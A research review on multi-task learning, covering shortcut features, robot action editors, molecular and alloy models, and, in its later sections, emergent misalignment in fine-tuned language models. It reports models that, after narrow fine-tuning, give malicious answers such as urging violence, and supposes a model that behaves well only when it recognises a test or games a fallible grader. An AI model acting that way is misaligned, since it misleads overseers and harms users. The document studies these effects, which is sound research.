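*CORE-MTL* (Wu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) divides the shared representation into two streams. The task heads use only the "semantic" stream, while the "residual" stream is meant to absorb details such as lighting and texture. Training penalises similarity between the streams and requires the two together to reconstruct the image. The method also generates a new image from the semantic stream of one image and the residual stream of another, and trains the network to give the first image's answers for it.

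They tested the method by training on street scenes from the video game GTA5 and testing on real ones from Cityscapes. The depth error fell from 0.135 for a plain multi-task network to 0.098. The segmentation score hardly changed, at 0.544 against 0.541. Elsewhere, the paper reports scores of 0.566 and 0.573 for what appear to be the same settings, so a difference of 0.003 means little.

In a harsher test, Wu and colleagues gave every class of object in Cityscapes its own artificial colour, then swapped the colours between classes in the test images. The segmentation score fell from 0.83 to 0.37 with CORE-MTL and from 0.78 to 0.34 with the plain network, so CORE-MTL stayed ahead but lost slightly more. Depth predictions worsened much less, with CORE-MTL's relative error rising from 28.3 to 32.2. Wu and colleagues read the test as evidence of robustness because CORE-MTL beat the five other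 methods they tried, but it still lost more than half its segmentation score. They included no single-task networks in this test, so it doesn't show whether sharing made the shortcut worse.

Colour identified the class perfectly during training, so the labels gave no sign that it was a residual detail, and training favoured keeping it in the semantic stream. The design is also limited because it can remove only details that no task needs. If the rail head needs information about rails, that information must stay in the semantic stream, where the road-type head can use it too.

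### When sharing helps

These studies used different data and methods, but they suggest that two conditions matter more than the number of tasks. One is whether the target task's own training data includes examples that contradict the shortcut. Such examples make up 10% of the guard-rail images, well under 0.1% of the question pairs, and none of the coloured-street data. Hill and colleagues similarly found that retraining the last layer tended to help only when the new data contained a larger share of exceptions. Contradictions in other tasks' data had little effect in the one study that tested them separately.

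The other condition is whether a head can ignore features meant for other tasks. Separate modules and sparse heads make this possible, but they don't ensure that the head ignores the right features. If rails and markings both predicted the road type perfectly, a head trained to use few features could drop either one, and it might well keep the rails if they are easier to detect. The ability to ignore a feature helps only if relying on that feature causes errors on some of the data.

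For the driving network, the most useful additions are therefore images of one-lane roads with rails and two-lane roads without them. These images need road-type labels, because labelling them only for rails would leave the road-type loss unchanged. If more images are hard to find, an engineer can give each existing exception nine times the weight of an ordinary image. The two labels then agree in half of the weighted data, and the rail term in the formula drops to zero. This works only for a link the engineer knows about. The pneumonia team rejected their networks because they feared the networks might have learned other patterns like the asthma rule without anyone noticing.

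## Robot policies trained on 2, 16 and 112 tasks

Most of the experiments so far compared one task with a handful. In *Sharing Corrections across Tasks*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to correct a robot's movements on 2, 16 or 112 tasks, then measured how the corrections affected 18 other tasks.

### A frozen policy and its editor

A robot policy is a network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Huang and colleagues used a version of the pretrained policy OpenVLA-OFT that had already been fine-tuned on all 130 tasks in LIBERO. LIBERO is a simulator in which a robot arm does household jobs, such as putting a bowl in a drawer. They froze the policy and added an editor, a smaller network that changes the policy's actions before the robot carries them out.

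At each decision the policy proposes five actions, $B$. Each action has seven numbers: three move the hand, three rotate it and one opens or closes the gripper. The editor receives $B$, the camera images, the instruction and the arm's current position (together, $c$) and outputs the edited actions $A$. The main experiments compare three designs:

- The rewriting editor produces all of $A$ itself.
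- The adjusting editor produces a change to add to the proposal, so $A=B+\Delta(c)$.
- The bounded editor also adds a change, but within fixed limits: $A=B+\Lambda\odot r(c)$, where each entry of $r$ lies between −1 and 1 and $\Lambda$ sets the largest change to each number.

Training penalises the rewriting and adjusting editors for departing from the proposal, in proportion to the mean squared difference between $A$ and $B$. The bounded editor has no such penalty, but it can change each of the six arm numbers by at most 0.1 and the gripper number by at most 2. Since commands run from −1 to 1, it can still turn a fully open gripper command into a fully closed one.

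The editors learn by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the robot completes the task and 0 if it doesn't. All the training tasks share one editor, but each task has its own critics, which are networks that estimate how likely a set of actions is to succeed. The robot doesn't need the critics after training, so the editor can run on tasks it never trained on.

The 18 held-out tasks include turning off a stove and placing a wine bottle on a cabinet. The editor had not trained on these tasks. The frozen policy had, but it still failed most of the time. For each task, Huang and colleagues ran 100 pairs of attempts from matching starting positions, one with the editor and one without. The change in average success is the share of attempts that the editor turned from failure to success minus the share it turned from success to failure.

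### From 2 tasks to 112

Without an editor, the policy succeeded in 18% of attempts on its training tasks when there were 2 of them, 22% when there were 16 and 19% when there were 112. On the held-out tasks, it succeeded in 23% to 24% of attempts. The last column below gives the share of those held-out successes that each editor turned into failures.

| Editor | Training tasks | Success on training tasks | Success on held-out tasks | Attempts rescued | Attempts destroyed | Policy's successes lost |
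|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | 2 | 87.0% | 5.4% | 4.1% | 21.6% | 94% |
| Rewriting | 16 | 93.0% | 40.3% | 24.9% | 8.4% | 35% |
| Rewriting | 112 | 94.7% | 57.6% | 40.4% | 6.2% | 27% |
| Adjusting | 2 | 92.0% | 19.7% | 10.7% | 14.2% | 61% |
| Adjusting | 16 | 91.6% | 45.1% | 27.9% | 6.7% | 28% |
| Adjusting | 112 | 94.7% | 53.7% | 35.2% | 4.9% | 21% |
| Bounded | 2 | 93.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 22.8% | 98% |
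| Bounded | 16 | 85.6% | 23.1% | 15.8% | 16.5% | 69% |
| Bounded | 112 | 93.6% | 50.0% | 36.8% | 10.2% | 44% |

The two training tasks were putting a bowl in a drawer and closing the drawer, and putting a book in a caddy. The bounded editor learned both very well but ruined the policy's performance on almost everything else it could do. The policy did worse on the held-out tasks with every two-task editor than with no editor.

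More robot practice doesn't explain the difference. The two-task bounded editor trained on 1.53 million robot actions. An early snapshot of the 112-task version reached 44.2% on the held-out tasks after 1.63 million actions and about a fifth as many updates. But it had 5,600 human demonstrations to learn from, compared with 100 for the two-task editor.

The table exaggerates the gain from training on 112 tasks instead of 16, because the 112-task editors also trained for nearly five times as many updates. But the advantage remains when training lengths are similar. Huang and colleagues trained each design three times, and every 112-task editor after about 121,000 updates beat every 16-task editor of the same design after 100,000.

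Narrow training also hurt performance on other tasks in RoboTwin, a different simulator with a two-armed robot and another frozen policy. An editor trained on four tasks raised success on them from 74.6% to 84.1%, but lowered it on 12 others from 71.0% to 25.2%. The researchers didn't train a broader editor there, so the evidence that broader training helps comes only from LIBERO.

### What carries over

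An editor might help on new tasks because it adapts its corrections to the situation, or because one fixed correction helps in nearly every situation. To distinguish these explanations, Huang and colleagues averaged each 112-task editor's corrections over its training tasks and applied that average at every decision, whatever the camera showed.

Replacing the bounded editor with the fixed adjustment lowered success from 48.4% to 45.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the bounded editor's benefit therefore needs no understanding of the scene. The same replacement lowered success much more for the other two editors, from 57.8% to 39.7% for the rewriting editor and from 53.6% to 41.6% for the adjusting editor.

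The baseline was also weaker than it had to be, because the experiments let the policy carry out only five actions between decisions instead of its usual eight. With eight, the policy alone succeeded in 41.2% of held-out attempts. The 112-task editors still beat that by 7 to 17 points, but the best 16-task editors only about matched it.

None of the editors made much use of the instruction. Giving an editor another task's instruction, while leaving the policy's unchanged, changed success by at most 1.7 points and barely changed the corrections. If two instructions called for different corrections in the same scene, the editor would have to infer which one was needed from the policy's proposed actions.

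### How many tasks are enough?

The effect depends on the editor's design. With 16 training tasks, the rewriting and adjusting editors helped, and the bounded editor had no clear effect. But a second bounded editor, which used fixed features from the frozen policy instead of learning its own from the images, reached 39.2% success on the held-out tasks after training on the same 16 tasks. Its success rate on those training tasks was only 56.9%, against 85.6% for the first bounded editor, so success on the training tasks was a poor guide to success on the held-out ones.

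An older study of language models, *Muppet* (Aghajanyan, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), suggested a threshold in the number of datasets above which multi-task training starts to help. *Muppet* added a multi-task stage between RoBERTa's pretraining and its fine-tuning on a final task, and compared versions trained on between 10 and about 50 datasets. On four of five test datasets, a multi-task stage with fewer than about 15 datasets left the model worse than the original RoBERTa. Beyond a turning point somewhere between 10 and 25, more datasets helped. On the fifth, a small dataset about whether one sentence implies another, performance improved from the start.

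That threshold won't necessarily hold elsewhere, because RoBERTa is tiny by current standards and the five test datasets were themselves part of the multi-task stage. The training method also mattered. With 35 datasets, mixing several in each update gave better results than using one at a time. On two datasets kept out of the multi-task stage, Aghajanyan and colleagues found that models trained on 34 to 40 datasets needed much less data to reach a given accuracy.

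Neither study separates the effect of having more tasks from the effect of having more varied ones. Each larger collection in *Muppet* contains the smaller ones plus new material, and the set of 112 robot tasks includes many more scenes than the set of two.

Some of the robot evidence suggests that variety in the training data matters. Huang and colleagues took equal numbers of images from the 2-task and 112-task training sets and measured the distance from held-out scenes to the nearest training image. It averaged 0.326 for 2 tasks and 0.159 for 112. The 112-task bounded editor also rescued 44.5% of attempts in scenes that contained a training task, but 27.3% in scenes that didn't. However, when they tried the 16-task editors on 96 further tasks, scene familiarity made little difference.

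A cleaner test would compare an editor trained on 112 varied tasks with one trained on 112 versions of putting a bowl in a drawer. The second set would have as many tasks but much less diversity.

### One matching task can be enough

In *Multi-Task Fine-Tuning Enables Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Atomistic Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got a large benefit from one extra task. They took a network pretrained to predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them, and adapted it to predict eight other properties of small molecules. They then tested it on molecules with unusually high or low values of those properties. The table compares three ways of adapting the network against training a new one from scratch.

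| Method | Accuracy on familiar molecules | Accuracy on unusual molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the whole network | 17.8% better | 5.6% better |
| Freeze the trunk and train a new head | 37% worse | 7.8% better |
| Fine-tune while still training on energies and forces | 17.3% better | 17.1% better |

Ordinary fine-tuning had blurred distinctions the network had learned earlier, such as the one between nitrogen and oxygen atoms. Continuing to train on the old task mostly preserved them. This method beat ordinary fine-tuning by an average of 7.8% on inorganic materials, including many unlike those in the training data.

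The relative improvements on familiar and unusual molecules match, which Zhang and colleagues describe as closing the generalisation gap, but the errors themselves still differ. For one property, the energy gap between a molecule's electron levels, the error on unusual molecules was still five times the error on familiar ones (0.0171 against 0.0034).

The result depended heavily on the choice of extra data. The successful version used energies and forces for organic molecules similar to those in the test. Switching to data on inorganic materials, catalysts or porous metal-organic solids raised the error on unusual molecules by 18% to 22%, and in two of the three cases the result was worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Errors on familiar molecules hardly changed, so a standard test would not have revealed the harm. Correct but poorly matched data also made a network worse in the case of Park's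 divergent task, distance.

### One task can swamp the others

In *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction*, Kang (2025) studied negative transfer with very uneven data. The dataset had 52,388 measurements of electrical resistance, 800 of hardness and 840 labels for whether an alloy forms a glass-like (amorphous) solid. Kang compared separate networks with a shared one that could also learn links between the tasks.

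Sharing lowered $R^2$, the share of variation a model explains, from 0.897 to 0.844 for resistance and from 0.832 to 0.694 for hardness. It raised the share of amorphous alloys found from 61.7% to 72.2%. But the AUC for that task fell slightly, from 0.923 to 0.912, so the network didn't rank alloys any better. Part of the gain may come from labeling more alloys as amorphous.

Kang then removed resistance measurements while keeping all the hardness data. The shared network's $R^2$ for hardness was 0.668 with all the resistance measurements and 0.866 with only 5,000 of them. A network trained on hardness alone reached 0.868 in a related experiment. The quantity of resistance data therefore caused most of the harm, but sharing brought no clear benefit even when the data were better balanced.

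Kang also blames conflicting gradients, but the evidence for this is weaker. Gradients conflict only when the angle between them is above 90°. Idealised formulas give an angle of 66° to 75° between the resistance and hardness gradients, and the measured gradients were almost exactly perpendicular on average. However, a method that removes the conflicting part of each gradient raised hardness from 0.761 to 0.855, so conflicts at individual steps may still matter.

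A task that repeats information from another task adds little. Kang calculated each alloy's thermal conductivity from its resistance and used it instead of hardness as an extra task. The $R^2$ for resistance was 0.874, compared with 0.897 with hardness. But that difference is small compared with the variation within the paper, where another experiment with the same three original tasks gave about 0.84.

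Having hundreds of tasks doesn't remove the risk of negative transfer either. *Characterization of Transfer Using Multi-task Learning Curves* (Millinghoffer, Bolgár and Antal, 2026) uses a network with 244 heads to predict which proteins a compound acts on, and notes that negative transfer persists in that field.

### The successes an average can hide

The 112-task bounded editor raised the policy's average success on the held-out tasks from 23% to 50%, but 183 of the 420 attempts that succeeded without the editor failed with it. Chance explains only a small part of these failures. When Huang and colleagues ran the policy twice without an editor, about 2% of all attempts changed from success to failure, compared with 10.2% with the editor.

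Most of the losses came from five tasks that the policy already completed at least half the time. On these tasks, the bounded editor turned 24.6% of attempts from failure to success and 26.8% from success to failure. The success rate for placing the wine bottle on the cabinet fell from 55% to 24%.

If a user switches the bounded editor off for those five tasks, average success over all 18 rises by only 0.6 points, but the share of attempts destroyed falls from 10.2% to 2.7%. Comparing only average success would miss a large difference for someone who relies on the robot for those five tasks. To make this change, the user must know in advance which tasks the policy does well.

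A simpler remedy, halving every correction, raised the bounded editor's success from 49.3% to 58.3% and cut the share of attempts it destroyed from 11.5% to 5.6%. The other two designs benefited less. Rules that shrank corrections mainly in unfamiliar situations did no better than one that shrank them all equally. In RoboTwin, though, even with its corrections halved, the four-task editor still destroyed 40.5% of attempts on other tasks.

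### New tasks in the same simulator

The held-out tasks use the same robot arm, cameras and simulated physics as the training tasks, so success on them doesn't show how the editor would handle a heavier bottle, a sticking drawer or a real kitchen.

The reward depends only on completing the task, so an editor isn't penalized for knocking over a glass on the way. A robot can also meet the test for completion without doing the task as intended. Huang and colleagues excluded one RoboTwin task, putting bottles in a bin, partly because a robot could be marked successful by knocking a bottle off the table into the target area.

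Further training quickly undid much of what the editors had learned. Huang and colleagues trained the 112-task editors on one more task for 25,000 updates, then retested them on 16 of the original tasks. Success rates fell from nearly 90% to 23% for the rewriting editor, 25% for the adjusting editor and 5% for the bounded editor. The policy alone succeeded about 24% of the time.

When half of each training batch was recorded data from those 16 tasks, the adjusting editor stayed at 54% on them, with no loss on the new task. The bounded editor stayed at only 21%, still below the policy alone. The recordings covered exactly the tasks in the test, so results on the other 96 tasks may have been worse.

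## Language models: narrow fine-tuning that changes behaviour broadly

Training the robot editors on one more task destroyed skills they already had. Developers of language models also take a network that has learned a great deal and train it further on something narrow. The model may then keep most of its abilities but, more strangely, start to behave badly on subjects the new data doesn't cover.

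### Is next-word prediction multi-task learning?

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Different texts call for different skills. Continuing "17 + 25 =" takes addition, continuing a French sentence followed by "In English:" takes translation, and continuing the last chapter of a detective story may take working out who did it. If we sort the training text into kinds, and kind $t$ makes up a share $\pi_t$ of the tokens, the loss is

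$$L(\theta)=\sum_t \pi_t\,L_t(\theta).$$

This has the same form as the driving network's loss, with the shares as weights, except that nobody draws up the list of tasks. The formula alone is little evidence that the model is learning several tasks, since we could also split the steering loss into losses on sunny and cloudy images without making steering two tasks. The comparison is useful only because different kinds of text require different mappings from input to output.

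The weight of each kind of text in the training loss depends on how common that text is, and nobody chooses it directly either. If sums make up one token in 10,000 and learning to add lowers the loss on those tokens by 2, the average loss falls by only 0.0002. A model can therefore have a very low average loss and still lack a rare skill.

The biggest difference is that a language model, like Park's transformers, uses one output layer for every task, and the text indicates which task to do. An engineer can retrain the driving network's steering head without changing its road-type head. A language model has no separate heads, so fine-tuning it on one subject can change its answers on any other.

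Training on so many kinds of text produces very capable models that are still uneven. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants. Small error rates add up, so a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. Each family grew from a question that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong, so the questions aren't a random sample of easy ones.

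These are failures of ability. Fine-tuning can also change what a model does with abilities it keeps.

### Insecure code and malicious answers

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. Afterwards the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence to someone who needed money quickly, and it argued for wiping out humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

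The rate of misaligned answers depended on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. In the usual scoring method, a second language model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so gibberish doesn't count.

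The most informative control kept the flawed code but presented it as material for a security course. Fine-tuning on this version caused little broad misalignment, so the flaws alone can't explain the effect. The apparent intention behind them seems to matter.

That control gave a different result when Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B, a much smaller open model, and scored 400 answers from each version. If anything, the versions trained on the educational code gave misaligned answers more often, at 4.5% to 8.0%, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for those trained on insecure code.

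Controls with correct answers have been more consistent. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, but the matching sets of correct answers didn't. When asked for ways to make money fast, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtle mistakes caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so it isn't simply the loss of that training.

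### Some models barely change

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and left out test questions from the same subject as the training data. If a behaviour's rate is $r$ before fine-tuning and $r'$ after it, the score is

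$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r},$$

the rise as a share of the largest possible rise. A behaviour that goes from 50% to 75% scores 0.5, as does one that goes from 0% to 50%. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets. Capability is the average of three standard tests.

| Model | Average shift, all behaviours | Shift in deception | Change in capability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 |
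| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 |

Fine-tuning on matching datasets with good answers caused almost no shift. The two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed least, but this may not mean that they are safer. The fine-tuning method adds small trainable pieces to a frozen model. In Qwen3.8-27B, those pieces reached attention, which moves information between tokens, in only 16 of 64 layers, so the method may have been less able to change that model.

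A single misalignment rate can miss changes in specific behaviours. Across the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code gave an average rate of 0.00 on Betley's eight questions but raised the discrimination score by an average of 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

Domingues and colleagues found no clear link between a model's size and its susceptibility, but Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that larger models were more susceptible. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only 2 of their 12 open models showed it consistently across training runs with different random seeds. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of the differences in their table could be due to chance.

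Stopping fine-tuning early is worth trying as a way to limit the misalignment, but it doesn't look like a dependable fix. Schreiber and Goldstein report that the misalignment appears late, after the model has nearly finished learning the narrow task. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried various learning schedules and found no run that clearly behaved better while learning the narrow task equally well.

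### A feature for bad characters

Wang and colleagues looked inside GPT-4o to find out why fine-tuning a model on code can change its advice about money. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. They trained it on activations from pretraining text, which gave 2.1 million features, and then used 44 test questions to compare the features' activity before and after fine-tuning.

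To find out which features affect behaviour, they took the 1,000 whose activation had risen most and tested each by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations as it writes. Ten features stood out, and the strongest, which they named "toxic persona", is most active on pretraining text that quotes morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Several of the other nine were related to sarcasm or deliberately bad advice.

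The proposed explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate the many kinds of character in its training text. Fine-tuning that rewards bad code or bad advice strengthens a malicious or sarcastic character, because such a character makes those outputs more likely. The model then also takes on that character's other traits.

A toy example shows why training might take this route. Suppose a model's tendency to write insecure code is $u+2v$, where $u$ affects only code and $v$ is a character feature that affects all its answers. Both start at zero, and fine-tuning has to raise the total to 5. The gradient is proportional to $(1,2)$, so $v$ rises twice as fast as $u$, and training stops at $u=1$ and $v=2$. Raising $u$ alone to 5 would confine the change to code, but raising $v$ reduces the loss faster. With Atlantis, new facts failed to spread, possibly because training stored them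 in a direction that the other tasks did not use, whereas the model's other answers do use $v$.

The steering results don't rule out causes other than this feature for the broad change in behaviour. Models trained on different datasets activated different mixtures of the ten features, and those trained on insecure code had the most unusual mixture.

The toxic-persona feature may also work as an early warning. It was already more active when 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. Broad misalignment appeared with 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

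A surprisingly small amount of further training largely reversed the change. Wang and colleagues took the model misaligned by insecure code and trained it for another 35 steps, with four correct examples in each. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1% when the examples were secure code and to 0.5% when they were correct health advice. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so a model can score well on the usual misalignment questions and still have the original fault. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours hadn't fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

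### Replications and a rival explanation

The feature result holds beyond GPT-4o. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal and security answers. Misalignment rates reached 17% to 35%, compared with less than 0.5% after fine-tuning on good answers. About a fifth of the features they selected could cause misalignment through steering, while randomly chosen features almost never did. One selected feature produced a misalignment rate of 62% in a model fine-tuned only on good answers. The increase in a feature's activity didn't predict how strongly it affected behaviour.

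They also searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on the documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did. The form of the training data apparently matters as well as its subject.

Nadaf tested whether the relevant structure exists before harmful fine-tuning starts. He had the original Qwen model process identical answers under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one careful, and recorded how the activations differed. Across four unrelated subject areas, the differences lay largely in the same few directions. Removing those directions throughout harmful fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Removing the shared directions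 also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour it was being trained on, so it may have blocked learning from that data more generally. Removing them after training eliminated only about a third of the misalignment.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) looks for a shared mechanism in another way, by comparing the locations of attention heads (units within the attention layers). Three of the five highest-ranked heads in each misaligned model were in the same positions in every model. The paper notes that this doesn't prove the heads have the same function.

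Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea of a general evil character. Before fine-tuning, they measured how close each test question was to the harmful training data in the model's activations. After fine-tuning, the models gave worse answers to the closer questions, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. This figure somewhat overstates how well the method works, because it uses the best layer and averages questions in groups of up to 20, and single answers must be harder to predict. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that activations from before fine-tuning can predict which questions will get bad answers.

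Their evidence against one universal direction is stronger. In the open model Olmo, the directions associated with misalignment from medical and financial advice were similar (0.77, where 1 means identical), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical-advice model's own direction lowered its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the insecure-code model's direction from it instead raised its misalignment to 15.3%, so a correction derived from one model can make another worse.

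Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with models simply instructed to be evil. On average, only the fine-tuned models behaved worse on questions closer to the training data, and Li and colleagues take this as proof that fine-tuning doesn't install a persona. But in Olmo, the instructed model showed the pattern as strongly as the fine-tuned one (−0.66 against −0.65).

The two accounts are more compatible than this dispute suggests. Distance from the training data helps predict where misalignment will appear, but it doesn't explain why questions close to that data draw malicious answers instead of wrong ones. Persona features offer an explanation, and Wang and colleagues never claimed that every dataset activates the same mixture of them. The newer evidence rules out only the simpler idea of a single good–evil switch.

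It is also in doubt whether the misalignment is easy to reverse. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, misaligned Qwen2.5-14B by training it on risky financial advice, then seemed to restore it with 40 good examples. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (discussed in the next part) found that good data from almost any subject restored good behaviour, so recovery is real in some settings, but how quickly it happens is less certain.

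### Does broad pretraining cause the spread?

Multi-task training may contribute to emergent misalignment if pretraining on varied text creates shared features that fine-tuning then shifts, but this is an inference that none of these studies tested directly. To test it, researchers would need to pretrain several models on the same amount of text but different numbers of tasks, then give each the same harmful fine-tuning, much as the robot study varied the number of training tasks.

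The nearest experiment is in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026). It crosses three domains, or prompt topics (medicine, finance and sport), with four tasks the model has to do (advising, tutoring, criticising and summarising). After harmful fine-tuning on one of the 12 combinations, misalignment spread easily to the same task in other domains and less easily to other tasks in the same domain, so training on bad medical advice misaligns financial advice more than it misaligns medical summaries.

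They then pretrained a small network on an artificial language in which every task had two valid kinds of answer, one representing aligned behaviour and the other misaligned. Misalignment spread to more domains from tasks that the network had learned well, perhaps because it used the same computations for them in every domain. This fits the idea that shared computations spread the change in behaviour, but the comparison covers only six tasks.

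They also varied the share of "misaligned" answers in pretraining from 32.5% to 100%. On the hardest task, misalignment in other domains rose from about 7% to 15%, while on the easiest it stayed between 15% and 18%. The number of tasks didn't change, so this effect comes from the content of the pretraining data, not its variety.

The same distinction applies to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which pretrained language models on 500 billion tokens of general text and another 50 billion of selected text. Removing discussions of AI reduced later misalignment, but much less than adding invented text about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1% of all tokens.

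Nadaf varied breadth at a later stage, spreading a fixed amount of harmful fine-tuning data over one or four subjects. Training on four subjects made the model assign more probability to misaligned answers than the subjects' separate effects would predict. But the share of misaligned answers it wrote wasn't reliably higher (27% for the mixture and 15% on average for single subjects), and one pair of subjects reached 41%. A harmless mixture of four subjects also shifted the probability nearly as much as the harmful one. This is weak evidence that broader fine-tuning data increases misalignment.

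### Do abilities generalise further than values?

Many AI safety researchers worry that broad training makes a system competent in almost all situations without making it well-intentioned in as many. They argue that a lack of general ability hurts performance on nearly every task, but few tasks distinguish the values we want from others that produce the same behaviour in training.

Suppose a model trains on 1,000 equally weighted tasks, and a faulty way of adding numbers causes errors in 2% of its answers on 300 of them. This raises its average error by 0.6 percentage points. The motives "tell the truth" and "say whatever the grader will accept" lead to different answers only where the grader can be fooled, say in 1% of the answers on three tasks, or 0.003% of all answers. In those cases, the grader rewards the wrong motive. Adding another 10,000 tasks with reliable graders would improve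 the model's arithmetic but would not help separate the two motives.

The results of Domingues and colleagues fit this worry. Llama-3.3-70B lost less than two points of capability while its misalignment score rose by 0.306. But this isn't quite a fair comparison of values and capabilities, because the fine-tuning data targeted conduct directly. Fine-tuning on thousands of wrong sums might have damaged arithmetic just as badly. The share of coherent answers also fell by 11 percentage points, so the damage wasn't limited to conduct.

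A language model probably doesn't have to learn values from a few graded tasks, because human writing is full of praise, blame, promises and excuses, and predicting it well requires representing honesty and harm in some detail. But having these features doesn't ensure that the model will act on them. The same text also teaches it to imitate liars, and the persona results show that a little fine-tuning can be enough to make it act like one.

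Good behaviour can also generalise across domains. Fine-tuning on correct health advice suppressed misalignment caused by fine-tuning on insecure code, although health has no obvious connection to code. We wouldn't expect this if values generalised poorly. Values may also be easier to generalise than abilities. Recognising that a plan would hurt someone is often easier than carrying it out, so a system that can act in a new situation may already understand enough to act well.

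The health-advice evidence is limited because these models had already had extensive safety training, which Askin and colleagues suggest is one reason good behaviour returns so readily. The extra examples may restore an earlier state rather than teach anything that would hold in a new situation. The test questions are also morally easy, since recognising that robbing a bank is a bad answer doesn't require subtle values.

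So emergent misalignment shows that conduct can generalise very widely from narrow data, in a direction that depends on the data. It doesn't show that values generalise less than abilities. The worry about the two motives remains, because it concerns cases in which the training data don't favour either one.

### Broader alignment training

One proposal, circulated among alignment researchers in January 2026, is to put such cases into the training data. Developers would generate scenarios about decisions that ordinary chat seldom raises: whether to evade human control, what to do with an opportunity to gain power, and how to reason about one's own goals. They would also vary details that shouldn't matter, such as setting, length and format. Even a small share of these scenarios might help without doing much harm to the model's other abilities.

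The first half of the proposal directly addresses the argument about motives by adding examples where the motives would lead to different behaviour, much like adding images of one-lane roads with guard rails. The second half has some experimental support. Askin and colleagues' grid suggests that varying the task matters more than varying the topic, so a thousand scenarios about giving honest advice on different subjects may do less than a few hundred that also cover writing code, summarising and managing files. Format also matters. When Li and colleagues rewrote harmful datasets from advice into code, or from code into advice, without changing their content, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. Good behaviour may be equally sensitive to format, though none of these studies tested that.

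Someone still has to decide which answers are right. "Be helpful and avoid harm" doesn't settle whose interests count or how to weigh them, and generated scenarios will repeat their authors' assumptions. Training a model to reason about its goals is also risky if the rest of its training rewards something else, such as winning by any means. A capable model's reasoning might expose the contradiction and resolve it in favour of the rewarded behaviour.

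The most serious objection is that a model may learn to recognise the scenarios. A chatbot rarely gets a real chance to seize power, so a prompt that offers one looks like a test. The model can then meet the training objective by behaving well whenever it seems to be under test, which relies on a spurious correlation like the one involving the guard rails.

An invented example shows how misleading the results could be. Suppose a model behaves well 99% of the time when it takes a situation for a test and 80% of the time otherwise. It recognises 95% of tests and mistakes 5% of real situations for tests. Its test score is

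$$0.95\times0.99+0.05\times0.80\approx98\%,$$

but in use it behaves well only $0.05\times0.99+0.95\times0.80\approx81\%$ of the time. If more training on obvious scenarios raises the 99% to 100%, the test score rises to 99% and behaviour in use stays at 81%.

Domingues and colleagues cite work in which some remedies for emergent misalignment produced models that passed the standard tests but became misaligned again in particular contexts. This shows that the tests missed contexts that mattered, but it doesn't prove that the models recognised the tests.

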